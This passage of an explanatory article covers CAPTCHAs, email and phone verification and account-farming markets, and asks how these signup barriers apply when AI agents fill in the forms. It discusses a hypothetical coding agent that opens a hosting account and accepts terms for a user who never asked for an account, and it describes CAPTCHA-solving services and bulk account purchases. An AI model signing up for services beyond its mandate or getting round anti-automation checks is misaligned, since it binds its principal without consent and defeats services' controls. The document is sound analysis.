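# CAPTCHAs, Email Confirmation and Signup Forms When the User Is an AI Agent

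## What a signup page checks, and whom it expects

A signup barrier is any check that an online service makes before it gives a new user an account. Common barriers include a CAPTCHA, a code sent by email or text message, and a box to tick beside the terms of service. A CAPTCHA is an automatic test, such as a puzzle with distorted letters or street photographs, designed to be easy for people and hard for programs. Services introduced these checks largely to stop scripts from opening accounts in bulk, often to send spam.

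The new user on a signup page may now be an AI agent, a language model that takes actions with tools such as a browser or a command line. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent that operates interfaces for a user can stand in for a person at the steps that services guard against automation. Their benchmark, *HLL*, tests such agents on CAPTCHAs. Coding agents, which write, run and publish software, encounter signup pages more often than most agents because publishing even a small program takes several accounts. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, a term from the law of agency.

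### Publishing a small program as a person

Suppose a woman who sails has written a small web program that shows the tides at her harbour. She wants other people to read the code, reuse the part that calculates the tides, and open the finished page in a browser. To share the code, she needs an account at a code host, and GitHub is the obvious choice. The reusable part goes to a package registry, a public store from which programs download other people's code, such as PyPI for Python. The page needs a hosting company, such as Cloudflare, to run it on its servers.

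GitHub requires a personal account and a verified email address. A new user can sign up through Google or Apple, or fill in a form. GitHub's own instructions don't mention a puzzle, but *Creating Your Free GitHub Account*, an undated university handout, lists the steps as email address, password, username and then a CAPTCHA. Until users confirm their address, they cannot create a repository, which stores a project's code and its history. According to GitHub's *Verifying your email address*, they also cannot open an issue, comment on anyone else's work or generate an access token, and GitHub does not accept addresses from disposable domains. A real name is optional, and so are all other personal details unless the user pays or signs on behalf of a company.

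The Python Software Foundation's *Python Package Index (PyPI) Terms of Service* (2025) require a username and a valid email address, but no payment details for a free account. According to PyPI's *Common questions*, a user must verify the address before she can register a project or upload a file, and PyPI rejects any password that has appeared in a public data breach. She must also set up two-factor authentication, which requires something she owns as well as her password, such as an app that generates a regularly changing code or a USB key that she touches. Two-factor authentication mostly protects her account from thieves and does little to stop her from misusing PyPI herself.

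Even then, she cannot upload anything with her password. PyPI (2023) told its users that an upload needs an API token or a Trusted Publisher. An API token is a secret string that lets a program act on an account without a password, and a Trusted Publisher is an outside service she has authorized to publish for her. The Python Software Foundation (2020) pointed out that she can limit a token to one project and can revoke and replace it if it leaks, whereas she would have to change a leaked password in every automated process that used it.

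Cloudflare's form is the shortest of the three. According to *Create account*, the person signing up enters an email address and a password, and Cloudflare then emails her a link. *Verify email address* says she must follow the link and log in. Until she does, she can't do some tasks, such as adding a colleague to the account or changing her email address. Cloudflare also sends bills and usage notices to this address, and she uses it to recover the account if she loses her password.

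She needs a payment method for any of the paid products. Cloudflare's *Create billing profile* lists cards, PayPal and wallets such as Apple Pay. A card issuer may require 3D Secure, in which the bank checks with its customer before accepting the card. Cloudflare presents the payment method only as a way to pay and doesn't mention keeping abusers out, although a working card is much harder to get than an email address.

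Finally, she creates a token for the host. Following Cloudflare's *Create API token*, she logs in, names the token and chooses what it may read or edit. She can also set an expiry date or restrict the network addresses it works from. Cloudflare shows her the secret once and warns that anyone who has it can do whatever the token allows. She pastes it into a script, which can then publish each new version of the tide page while she is out on the water. Once she has one token, she can have a program create more for her.

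GitHub and PyPI let software act on an existing account, and they issue tokens for that purpose, but they forbid software from creating an account.

### Four jobs

The checks she has just been through serve four different purposes. It helps to distinguish them, because a check can still serve one long after it has stopped serving another.

One job of a signup page's checks is to show that a person is present, and the CAPTCHA is the check designed for this. Song and colleagues describe it as letting a visitor proceed on evidence of human presence rather than the mere ability to send requests. A correct answer suggests that somebody was at the keyboard for those few seconds, but it doesn't show who that was or whether a person will be using the account tomorrow. The written rule is broader than the test. GitHub states in its terms, effective from April 2026, "You must be a human to create an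 Account." The Python Software Foundation's terms for PyPI contain the same sentence, but the foundation acknowledges that it based them on GitHub's, so the match is weaker evidence of a consensus than if the two had been written independently.

Email confirmation is also meant to obtain an address that reaches someone. PyPI gives this as a reason for verifying email, and points to PEP 541, its policy on who may keep a project name. In a message on *PEP 541*, Guido van Rossum (2018) recalled that the mypy project could not use its own name on PyPI because an old, inactive project held it and the owner didn't answer email. Mypy got the name back under the policy. Registries have other reasons to write to maintainers. For instance, when a token appears on a public website, PyPI automatically revokes it and emails the account holder, who then has to work out how it leaked. These messages need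 to reach somebody who will read them and can act on them, but a confirmed address shows only that someone, or something, could open one message on the day of signup.

A barrier can also require a little time or money for each account. If signup takes three minutes, an honest newcomer hardly notices, but a spammer who wants a thousand accounts faces fifty hours of work and has to hire help or give up. PyPI's other stated reason for verifying email is that it makes creating many accounts automatically less practical. PyPI's pages rank well in search engines, so spammers regularly return to plant advertisements and phishing links. When its administrators cannot keep up, they may switch off new registrations, which blocks everyone who wants to sign up, including the sailor.

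A service can also limit signups by making users wait. Cloudflare lets a user open up to five additional free accounts, or have a program open them through the API, if she has been a user for at least seven days and already has full administrative rights on an account. The delay and the cap limit the number of extra accounts without requiring proof that a person is present. GitHub also sets a cap, allowing each person or legal entity one free account, plus one for a machine. But GitHub doesn't ask free users for their names, so it can hardly count people. In practice, the number of email addresses a user can confirm and the trouble of confirming them limit how many accounts she opens.

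The signup page's remaining job is to get agreement to the terms from a party who can be held to them. GitHub defines an account as a "legal relationship" with the company and makes the holder responsible for everything that happens under it. PyPI had used a terms-of-use document since 2005 that it updated only twice and that mainly protected PyPI and the foundation. *Introducing our new Terms of Service* (2025) says the new terms were meant to "formalize our relationship to users" and to prepare for new features, in particular accounts for organisations.

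The foundation may know the holder of a free account only by a username and an email address. It can suspend her at any time, with or without cause, and for most purposes suspension is the sanction. This deters the sailor, because she would lose her projects and her standing with the people who use them, but it doesn't deter somebody who can open a new account within hours. At least where no money changes hands, how firmly the terms bind a user therefore depends on what that user would lose, more than the legal language suggests.

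Most checks do more than one of these jobs. Confirming an email address gives the service a way to reach the user and also takes up her time. Requiring a payment card makes an account more expensive to open and links it to someone a bank has identified. A CAPTCHA provides evidence that a person is present and also takes a little effort. Once programs can solve the puzzle, it no longer provides that evidence, but it may still make opening a thousand accounts more expensive than it would be without a puzzle.

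### One person behind the form

All four jobs rest on the assumption that the same person fills in the form and benefits from the account. That person is also expected to work at human speed, read the mail, have seen the terms (or at least had the chance) and be someone who can be held responsible. Services seldom had reason to state this assumption, though GitHub comes close when it tells new users that a personal account "represents you as an individual".

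If the traits a signup page expects usually come together, then evidence that a person is at the keyboard is also evidence that the applicant is slow, that she probably wants the account for herself, and that there is someone to complain to. This is why services could rely so heavily on a puzzle about distorted letters. A few services, such as opinion polls, do need the user to be a person, but a hosting company mostly needs the other traits that used to come with one, such as having someone to complain to.

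The services had already slightly relaxed the assumption that a person will use the account. GitHub permits machine accounts, which exist only to perform automated tasks. Several people may direct one account, but an individual human must set it up, accept the terms on its behalf, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what it does. PyPI may allow machine accounts created before it introduced upload tokens and organisation accounts, which it designed for similar purposes. On both services, a person must complete the signup page before a program can use the account.

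Suppose the sailor asks a coding agent to put her tide program online, then goes to make dinner. The program needs a host and she has no hosting account, so the agent opens one in her name, accepts the terms, deploys the page and sends her a link. She is delighted. Nobody has lied about what the program is for, and no third party has been harmed.

Still, the roles are split between her and the agent. She gets the benefit, but the agent filled in the form at its own pace while she was in the kitchen, so no person was present at the signup page. If the agent gave her email address, the host can reach her, but she has never heard of the company and may well take a usage notice for spam. If it gave an address that only the agent reads, the host's warnings go to software that may have stopped running when the task ended. Signing up took neither of them enough effort to make her think twice, and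 a second account would have taken about as little.

The agent accepted the terms, and she has not seen them. GitHub's definition of a user includes whoever "directs the use of the Account in the performance of its functions", and the foundation uses the same words for PyPI. At a host with that clause, she might well count as the user of an account whose creation broke the rules. Whether a court would hold her to terms she never read is a difficult question of contract law.

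A simple fix is for her to open the account herself, confirm the address, read as much of the terms as she wants and give the agent a token limited to this one project. All four jobs would still get done, and GitHub's rules, for example, allow this arrangement. But people give such work to an agent to avoid the forms. Where the token is the only approved way in, the agent has to stop and wait for her at the point where she most hoped it would continue.

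### Three cases

The principal's instructions make a large difference. Suppose the sailor had told the agent to open an account with a particular host and put the page there. She would know about the account and want it, and she would accept the terms if somebody showed them to her. A barrier that stopped her agent would turn away a customer. The host lacks a way to connect the agent filling in the form with the woman who sent it.

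In the story as told, the principal never mentioned an account, so the agent signed up on its own initiative to finish the task. The line between this and a signup she authorized is vague. "Put this online" can reasonably include getting whatever hosting the agent needs. It is harder to read it as permission to open a second account when the first reaches a limit, or an account at a service with no obvious connection to tides. The further a signup is from anything the principal had in mind, the less it helps to say that a responsible person stands behind the agent, because she doesn't know there is anything to be responsible for.

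Signup barriers were built for agents run by people who mean harm, such as a spammer or someone who wants to plant malicious code in a registry. This kind of principal knows what the agent is doing and takes care that nobody can trace it back to him. The terms of service bind him formally but not in practice, and he reads the host's messages only if it suits him. The useful checks against him are therefore the ones that work without his cooperation. The most important are those that impose a cost on signing up. Tests for a person's presence also help, for as long as they can tell his software from a person.

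The completed forms may look identical to the service. GitHub's ban on accounts registered by "bots" or other automated methods covers all three cases, and a check that detects only automation will treat the sailor's agent and the spammer's agent the same way. To tell them apart, a service would have to learn something about the principal. GitHub and PyPI provide for applicants who act for someone else only when that someone is a legal entity, such as a company whose employee accepts the terms on its behalf. They then ask for more information about the company. They have no corresponding question for software that fills in the form on behalf of an individual.

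## 1997 to 2009: the CAPTCHA as a problem only people could solve

### Search engines and free mailboxes

One of the first CAPTCHAs protected the Add-URL form of the search engine AltaVista, where anyone could submit a web page that its crawler had missed. AltaVista ranked a page partly by how many others linked to it. Robinson (2002), in *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?*, describes how some site owners created thousands of pages that linked to their own and wrote programs to submit them all. In 1997 Andrei Broder and his colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation, the computer maker that owned AltaVista, put a character-reading test in front of the form. Broder told Robinson that spurious entries immediately fell by 95%.

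Broder, Mark Lillibridge, Martin Abadi and Krishna Bharat applied for a patent in April 1998. *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems* describes a server that picks random characters, prints them in mixed fonts, stretches or rotates them, and lays them over a confusing background such as a maze. The visitor has to type the characters. The inventors thought eight characters and a five-minute limit would be enough. They knew a person could still submit junk pages one at a time, but they expected the abuse to shrink to a "manageable trickle". They also suggested giving a password to anyone who behaved responsibly for a trial period, so that person could skip future riddles.

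Eran Reshef, Gil Raanan and Eilon Solan had much the same idea at about the same time, and filed a provisional patent application in December 1997. Their later application, *Method and system for discriminating a human action from a computerized action*, covers distorted letters, sounds, pictures and questions in ordinary language. They also wanted to slow down programs that guess passwords. The cryptographer Moni Naor had proposed such a test too, in an unpublished manuscript, *Verification of a human in the loop*. *A History of Human Interaction Proofs* (ramimac, 2023) dates the manuscript to 1996, although others cite it as 1997.

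In September 2000 Udi Manber, Yahoo's chief scientist, told computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University about programs that posed as people in Yahoo's chat rooms to advertise products or collect personal information. Other programs signed up for hundreds of free email accounts and sent spam from them. Manuel Blum, a cryptographer, and his doctoral student Luis von Ahn led a group there that designed puzzles to keep such programs out. The group didn't know about AltaVista's test. They named the puzzles CAPTCHAs, for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A computer judges a CAPTCHA, whereas in Alan Turing's original test a person asks questions to work out which of two hidden players is a computer.

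Robinson was using the name CAPTCHA by April 2002, though people sometimes date it to the group's 2003 paper. Yahoo had already added one of the puzzles to its signup page when Robinson wrote. The full version, Gimpy, showed seven distorted, overlapping words, and users had to identify three of them. Manber worried that it would put off customers, so Yahoo used EZ-Gimpy, which showed one word. PayPal had introduced a similar test against fraud in 2001, according to ramimac.

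### The definitions of 2003

Cryptographers usually can't prove that a cipher is unbreakable, so they show that anyone who broke it could also do something nobody knows how to do, such as factor a very large number quickly. In 2003 von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA*, tried to justify their puzzles in the same way. They saw no way to prove that no program could pass a test that people pass, because they regarded the human brain as such a program. So they replaced factoring with an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence, which any program that passed the test could be used to solve.

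Their first definition concerns people. A visitor's success on a test is the probability of passing it. A test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of people have a success greater than β. If α is 0.9 and β is 0.95, for instance, at least nine people in ten must each pass more than 95% of the time. The only way to establish this is to try the test on people.

The second definition concerns the problem behind the test. An AI problem consists of a set S of instances, a probability distribution D that determines how often each instance comes up, and a function f that gives the right answer to each. For distorted text, the instances are pictures and f gives the word in each picture. Some people must be able to solve the problem. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and never takes longer than τ. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current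 program is such a solution and AI researchers agree that one would be hard to find. Hardness therefore depends on what researchers know and believe at the time, and a problem can stop being hard as that changes.

A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it is (α, β)-human executable and anyone with a program whose success on it is greater than η could use that program to build a (δ, τ) solution to some (δ, τ)-hard AI problem. The threshold η allows for programs that occasionally pass by luck.

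Von Ahn and colleagues also require the test's code to be public. The only secret is the random choices the computer makes for each visitor. They rule out tests that depend on a secret database of answers, because somebody who obtained the database could pass without advancing AI.

### An example with ten pictures

Von Ahn and colleagues prove by reduction that a program that passes a test they call MATCHA can be used to solve the underlying problem. Suppose the test has a public set of ten pictures. The computer shows the visitor one of them next to a distorted picture and asks whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. Half the time it is. A visitor who correctly answers "yes" passes, and one who correctly answers "no" gets another pair. Any wrong answer fails.

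The hard problem behind MATCHA is to work out which of ten original pictures a distorted picture came from. Suppose a researcher has a program that passes MATCHA 99% of the time. She pairs the distorted picture with each original, runs the program on every pair, and picks one at random from the originals for which it answers "yes".

A program this good can miss a true match at most 1% of the time, and it can mistake a false match for a true one at most 2% of the time. So the right original is among those she keeps with probability at least 0.99, and on average at most 0.2 wrong ones are there with it. She is choosing from at most 1.2 pictures on average, which gives her a probability of at least 0.99/1.2, or 0.825, of naming the right one. If she had guessed, it would have been 0.1. For n pictures and a program with success η, the general result is

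δ ≥ η / (1 + 2n(1 − η)).

The guarantee weakens quickly as the set grows. With 10,000 pictures, the formula guarantees a correct solution from the same 99% program only about 0.5% of the time. That is about fifty times better than guessing, but few people would call the problem solved. MATCHA is also a poor test if a site uses it only once, since a program that always answers "yes" passes half the time.

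A site can repeat a test to make it stricter. If the best program passes 10% of the time, it will pass twice in a row only 1% of the time. But people also make mistakes, and someone who passes 90% of the time will pass twice in a row only 81% of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues show that a site can solve this problem by giving more rounds and accepting anyone who passes more than a certain number of them. With enough rounds, the site can tell people from programs as reliably as it wants, even if their pass rates differ only slightly, though few people would complete dozens of puzzles to open an email account.

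For the distorted words that sites used, the reduction is trivial because passing the test and solving the hard problem are the same task, finding the word in a picture. The test's security therefore depends entirely on whether those words are hard for a program to read.

### Either way a gain

Von Ahn and colleagues called a CAPTCHA a "win-win situation" because either it remains unbroken and a site can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and a useful AI problem is solved. Blum expected programs to solve all such problems eventually, and von Ahn told Robinson, "We want people to break our Captchas". Another member of the group pointed out that better machine reading could help scan the Library of Congress, and that software for filtering out background noise could improve hearing aids.

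Programs soon began to solve these puzzles. By 2002 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, at the University of California, Berkeley, had a program that passed EZ-Gimpy. Von Ahn and colleagues put its success rate at roughly 80%, and Baird and Luk, in *Protecting Websites with Reading-Based CAPTCHAs*, put it at 83%. According to ramimac, the Berkeley team achieved 30% on the full Gimpy. Harry Foundalis, after years of work, had already written a program that solved another of the Carnegie Mellon puzzles, in which visitors had to sort patterned blocks into two groups.

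*Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005) reports experiments in which programs, told roughly where each character was, read single distorted characters at least as well as people under all the kinds of distortion then in common use. People's remaining advantage in text tests was therefore largely in finding where one character ended and the next began. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues reported in *reCAPTCHA* that by 2008 researchers had published success rates above 90% against some widely used text tests.

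A program can defeat a test with a success rate far below 83%, because it can keep trying. At 83% it needs an average of 1.2 attempts per account, and at 5% it needs 20, which is little extra work for a spammer. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues counted a test as broken at 5% and cited a convention that no program should pass more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Breaking Yahoo's CAPTCHA brought the promised gain for research on machine reading, at least if Mori and Malik were right that their program represented significant progress in recognising text generally. It did not help Yahoo, which had installed the test to keep spammers out. When a CAPTCHA breaks, the site has to find another one, and its users may have to put up with a harder puzzle. The argument that a break is still a gain adds up benefits to different parties, while the site that relied on the test bears the loss.

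Von Ahn and colleagues had a partial answer to this. A CAPTCHA only has to stay secure for the few minutes a visitor takes to answer it, whereas an encrypted letter may have to stay secret for decades. When a program breaks one puzzle, the site can switch to another, and the program cannot open accounts in the past. This defense depends on a steady supply of problems that are easy for people and hard for programs, which would run out if Blum was right that programs would eventually solve them all.

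The benefit to AI is also uncertain. EZ-Gimpy came with no proof that a program able to read its words could read words distorted in other ways. Malik himself told Robinson that effort spent on a program for one particular puzzle would be wasted, because a simple change to the puzzle would defeat the program. Science benefits only if the person who breaks a CAPTCHA publishes the method. A spammer with a better reading program has good reason to keep it secret, and one who pays people to read the words has not solved any AI problem.

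### Two words, one of them unknown

The Carnegie Mellon researchers launched the first reCAPTCHA in 2007, and it was useful even if nobody broke it. They estimated that people were typing more than 100 million CAPTCHAs a day, at several seconds each, and they wanted to use that time to transcribe old books and newspapers. The text-recognition programs of the day failed on about a fifth of the words in faded print.

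reCAPTCHA ran two such programs on each scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or if the word was not in an English dictionary, the system distorted its image further and showed it to a visitor next to a control word, whose answer it already knew. The visitor had to type both and couldn't tell which was which. If she got the control word right, the system let her through and recorded her other answer as a plausible guess.

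The system accepted a guess once it had 2.5 votes, counting each person's answer as one vote and each program's as half. Two people were enough if they and one of the programs agreed, and about two-thirds of the words needed only two people. If the first three people agreed but neither program matched them, the system accepted their answer and used the word as a control word from then on. It discarded a word as unreadable once six people had rejected it.

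Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues tested reCAPTCHA on fifty *New York Times* articles printed between 1860 and 1970. It got 99.1% of the words right, about as many as professional transcribers, while an ordinary text-recognition program got 83.5%. In its first year it transcribed more than 440 million words. Visitors passed 96.1% of the time and took about thirteen seconds, no longer than on an older kind of CAPTCHA.

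The researchers also tested reCAPTCHA against the programs that had broken older text tests, and the programs failed every time. Any program that did better would be useful, for much the same reason as in the 2003 reduction. Control words came from the roughly 4% of scanned words that both text-recognition programs had failed to read, so a program that could read half of them would raise those programs' accuracy by about two percentage points.

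reCAPTCHA did not quite meet the 2003 standard for a CAPTCHA, though. Its designers acknowledged that their case for its security relied on nobody having compromised their database of answers, and the 2003 paper had ruled out any test that depended on keeping a database secret. They seem to have accepted a weaker guarantee to get a more useful test. Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, and later versions relied less on reading and more on how a visitor's browser behaved.

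### Visitors who cannot see the picture

Blind people often use the web through a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on a page. A screen reader cannot read out a CAPTCHA, because the designers distorted the word to stop programs from reading it. The early inventors knew that some visitors would need an alternative. The AltaVista patent includes a version in which a speech synthesizer reads out the characters with added noise, and the Carnegie Mellon group made puzzles from distorted sounds.

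An audio version helps a blind visitor who hears well, but not someone who is both deaf and blind. An attacker can also choose either version, so a site that offers both is only as secure as the one that is easier to break.

For this reason, von Ahn and colleagues wanted a plain-text test, which a screen reader could speak or send to a braille display. They considered asking visitors whether a paragraph made sense, but the computer giving the test would have to write the paragraphs itself, and programs were about as good at judging text as at producing it. They left the problem of designing a text-based test open.

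The definition allows a CAPTCHA to exclude some people. If 95% of people pass a test easily, it is human executable with α = 0.95, even if the other 5% fail every time. Von Ahn and colleagues note that a visitor's language or disability may affect their success, and mention people with colour blindness, but the definition doesn't require a site to offer these visitors another way in.

### Ability and permission

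CAPTCHAs block screen readers, which are programs that work for a person, along with spammers' scripts. The 2003 definition doesn't distinguish between the two because it covers only what a visitor can do, not whether the site's owner would welcome the visitor or whether a program is acting for someone entitled to use the site.

The inventors of the 1990s had a view about whether programs should be allowed in. The AltaVista patent describes a way to turn away automated "agents" that are "operating on behalf of users", meaning scripts. One reason was that an advertisement has no value if only a program sees it. Reshef, Raanan and Solan wanted to keep out even harmless programs, such as ones that compared prices for shoppers. These inventors would probably have wanted to stop the sailor's coding agent too. But their tests checked only whether the visitor could read the characters or recognise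 the sounds. That was enough to enforce the owner's wishes as long as no script could do so, but a program that can read the characters gets in even if the owner doesn't want it there.

Website owners could already add a tag to a page to request that search engines not index it, and von Ahn and colleagues observed that the large search companies respected these requests. They recommended CAPTCHAs for owners who wanted a guarantee. A program can ignore the tag, but a CAPTCHA blocks any program that can't solve it, including well-behaved ones.

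Most of the abuse that prompted these tests was a matter of quantity. Baird and Luk describe it as actions that are tolerable when individuals perform them occasionally but abusive when programs repeat them many times. In 1999, for example, Slashdot asked its readers to vote for the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own schools. Each of the two schools ended with more than 21,000 votes, while no other school reached 1,000. If each student's program had voted only once, the poll would have been no worse than if the students had voted by hand, but a CAPTCHA would have blocked those votes too.

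It would also have let through a person who voted all day, and Yahoo had the same problem with email accounts. Manber told Robinson in 2002 that account abuse had kept rising after Yahoo installed its test, and that some companies seemed to be employing people to spend hours a day opening accounts. He said "the real problem" was "how to tell that somebody is the same person". A CAPTCHA checks each answer separately, so it can't show that one person has opened hundreds of accounts in a day.

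## Email and phone codes: the signup barrier as a price, 2000s to 2025

To notice one person opening hundreds of accounts, a service can require a different email address or phone number for each account. But it has to check that the applicant controls the address or number and didn't invent it or enter somebody else's.

### A secret sent to a mailbox

When the sailor enters her email address on a signup form, the service generates a long random string, called a token, and stores it with her unfinished account and an expiry time, perhaps a day ahead. It then emails her a link containing the token. When she follows the link, her browser sends the token back to the service. If it matches the stored copy and hasn't expired, the service marks the address as confirmed and cancels the token so that nobody can use it again.

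Some services email a short code instead, which the user types into the signup page. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, and a program could quickly try them all, so the service has to limit guesses and make the code expire within minutes. With five guesses, a program that can't read the email has a one in 200,000 chance of finding the code.

A returned token proves control of the mailbox only at that moment, and the same person may have many other mailboxes. Each mailbox also requires a signup, so an email check is only about as hard to pass as signup at the most lenient mail provider the service accepts. The security company DomainTools complains in *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026) that almost every digital service asks for an email address, while the major mail providers are notoriously lax about fraud. Some companies now sell mailboxes for AI agents.

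### A code sent to a phone

A phone check works the same way, except that the service sends the code by text message or reads it out in an automated call. A free mailbox costs its provider almost nothing, but a mobile number normally comes with a SIM card, the chip that identifies a subscriber to the network. Somebody has to buy the card, and in some countries the buyer must show photo ID.

A service can also learn more from a phone number than from an email address. Twilio's *Account Security Best Practices*, a guide from a company that sells messaging and verification services, explains that a service can look up whether a number belongs to a mobile, a landline or an internet phone line, and whether the customer has a contract or a prepaid plan. Twilio warns that internet numbers are easier to get and often riskier. A service that accepts them gives up some of the scarcity that made phone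 numbers attractive.

A phone code, like an emailed token, proves control only at one moment. The security company Trend Micro points out in *Can You Rely on OTPs?* that someone creating accounts in bulk needs access to the phone only once. India has tried to close this gap for messaging apps. Its "SIM binding" rules, described in the International Bar Association's *India's SIM-binding mandate*, tie an account continuously to the SIM card of a subscriber whom the phone company has identified. According to the trade publication Commsrisk, the government postponed the deadline from the end of February 2026 to the end of that year.

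### Paying people to solve puzzles

By the end of the 2000s, anyone could go online and buy the kind of labour that Manber had suspected was behind Yahoo's unwanted accounts, and researchers began to study its price.

For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues paid eight services to solve CAPTCHAs from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA, sending each service one puzzle every five minutes for up to five months. They also signed up as workers at two of the sites that supplied the labour, and interviewed the owner of one service, whom they call Mr. E. They never used the answers to enter a website.

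The services charged $1 to $20 per thousand puzzles. At all but one of them, 86% to 89% of the answers were correct, and a typical answer took 14 seconds. The accuracy figures are approximate because Motoyama and colleagues had no answer key and treated the most common answer to each puzzle as correct. When they checked about a thousand puzzles by hand, the most common answer was wrong for just over 8%.

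Advertisements in 2007 offered workers as much as $10 per thousand puzzles, but by 2010 the usual rate was $0.75 and some people worked for $0.50. Motoyama and colleagues assumed that each puzzle took ten to thirteen seconds, which makes $0.75 per thousand about $0.25 an hour. To find out where the workers lived, the researchers sent the services puzzles in 21 languages, with Klingon as a control, and puzzles asking for the current time. Of the recognisable times they received, 78% matched China's time zone.

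A program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of puzzles would have to run more than 65 million times before it became cheaper than workers at $0.50 per thousand puzzles. The website could change its puzzle long before then. Mr. E had tried such programs and called them "a big waste of time". Paid human solving also outlasted the distorted-word puzzles of that period. After its 2021 report on stolen passwords, the security company F5 published *I Was a Human CAPTCHA Solver*, by an investigator who had taken a job at one of the solving businesses.

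These CAPTCHAs met the 2003 definition, since people were solving them and programs mostly weren't, but they didn't keep spammers out. Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA should be judged by how much it reduces an attacker's profit. They illustrated this with an estimate that one spam message earned about $0.00001. If a solved CAPTCHA costs $0.001, a spammer has to send a hundred messages from a new mailbox to recover that cost, and loses money if the mail provider closes the mailbox sooner. They cautioned that the estimate came from one study of a different kind of spam.

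### Buying accounts by the thousand

Customers could also buy accounts that had already passed all the checks. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents, and the merchants' prices barely changed. They filled 70% of the orders within a day and 90% within three days.

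According to Twitter's records, merchants had confirmed an email address for 77% of the accounts. These accounts cost $47 per thousand on average, 56% more than the $30 charged for accounts without a confirmed address. Mailboxes sold for only $5 or $6 per thousand, so they don't explain most of the $17 difference. Thomas and colleagues suggest that merchants also charged for the trouble of answering the emails. But this was an observational comparison of different merchants, and those who confirmed addresses may have charged more for other reasons.

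The CAPTCHA results are harder to interpret. Twitter showed a CAPTCHA only when several signups came from the same network address, and merchants had solved one for 35% of the accounts. When merchants faced a CAPTCHA, 92% of their attempts failed, but this didn't noticeably interrupt the supply of accounts.

Thomas and colleagues used patterns in the accounts they had bought to find several million more from the same merchants, and Twitter disabled 95% of them. Merchants didn't noticeably raise their prices or deliver more slowly afterwards. But 90% of the accounts the researchers bought immediately after the purge were already suspended when delivered. At that rate, a buyer who pays four cents per account spends forty cents for each one that works.

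Phone checks seemed to raise prices much more. Merchants advertised Facebook accounts for $0.10 without a verified phone number and $0.45 to $1.50 with one, or 4.5 to 15 times as much. Thomas and colleagues weren't permitted to buy Facebook accounts, so they couldn't confirm that these offers were genuine. They also report that phone-verified accounts cost up to 150 times as much as Twitter accounts, but that figure seems to compare the most expensive Facebook account with the cheapest Twitter one.

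Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined 300,000 others that Google had disabled for abuse (*Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, 2014). Prices in their first round of purchases ranged from $85 to $500 per thousand accounts. Every account worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month. Abusers typically had access to a phone number for less than an hour, while ordinary users kept theirs for about a month.

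During the study, the price of phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30% to 40%. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues traced the drop to free internet phone numbers, which had made the phone check much cheaper to pass. In January 2014 Google blocked some internet numbers and limited others to verifying one account each, and the price returned to its earlier level. Merchants adapted by changing where they got their numbers. One carrier had supplied 80% of the numbers behind the accounts the researchers bought before Google's change, but only 12% by April, when some of the rest came from internet phone companies that hadn't appeared before. Because a falling price may mean that a defense has stopped working, the researchers recommend watching black-market prices as an early warning.

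### What a text message cost in 2025

More recent prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks what sellers charge to receive a verification text for someone else's account. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) introduced the index with a year of daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

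According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. They preferred sellers that published both their prices and the number of verifications available, and used four sellers at any one time. Each average gives more weight to the countries and platforms with more verifications for sale. The index uses advertised prices and quantities, so it doesn't show how many verifications were sold.

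The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of one verification in the year to July 2025: $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. One card can receive codes for hundreds of platforms, so sellers can spread its cost over many accounts. Roozenbeek described the costs as "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post.

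The average price of a verification also varied by platform, from $0.08 for Shopify, $0.10 for X and $0.12 for Amazon to $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Users of the two messaging apps can see each other's phone numbers, and therefore the country an account comes from, so someone posing as a local voter needs a local number. On Facebook, they can use an account registered wherever numbers are cheapest.

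Prices before elections fit this explanation. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. The increases suggest extra demand for local numbers, but prices alone aren't enough to establish who was buying the numbers or why.

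A low price doesn't guarantee a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number, because many platforms now reject virtual numbers from business phone services. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, bought fake engagement on several platforms for a 2024 report and found that the ease of registration and the price of SMS verification also varied by platform.

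### The cost of a usable account

The studies of this market suggest a simple model. Suppose a signup page has several checks, and passing them costs c₁, c₂ and so on for each attempt. If a share s of attempts produces an account the abuser can use, the average cost of a usable account is

C = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / s.

Opening accounts in bulk is profitable only if each account is worth more than C to the abuser. Motoyama and colleagues did the same calculation for a single check. If a service charges $2 per thousand puzzles and 70% of its answers are correct and arrive in time, a thousand useful answers cost $2/0.7, or about $2.86.

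Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues list enough prices to apply the model to Google accounts in 2014. Where they give a range, the table uses the more expensive end. They found 15,000 to 30,000 network addresses on sale for $250 a month, and the table assumes the abuser uses each address for one account.

| Check | Cost for 1,000 attempts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA solved by a person | $0.70 | 0.3% |
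| Email address | $8 | 3.5% |
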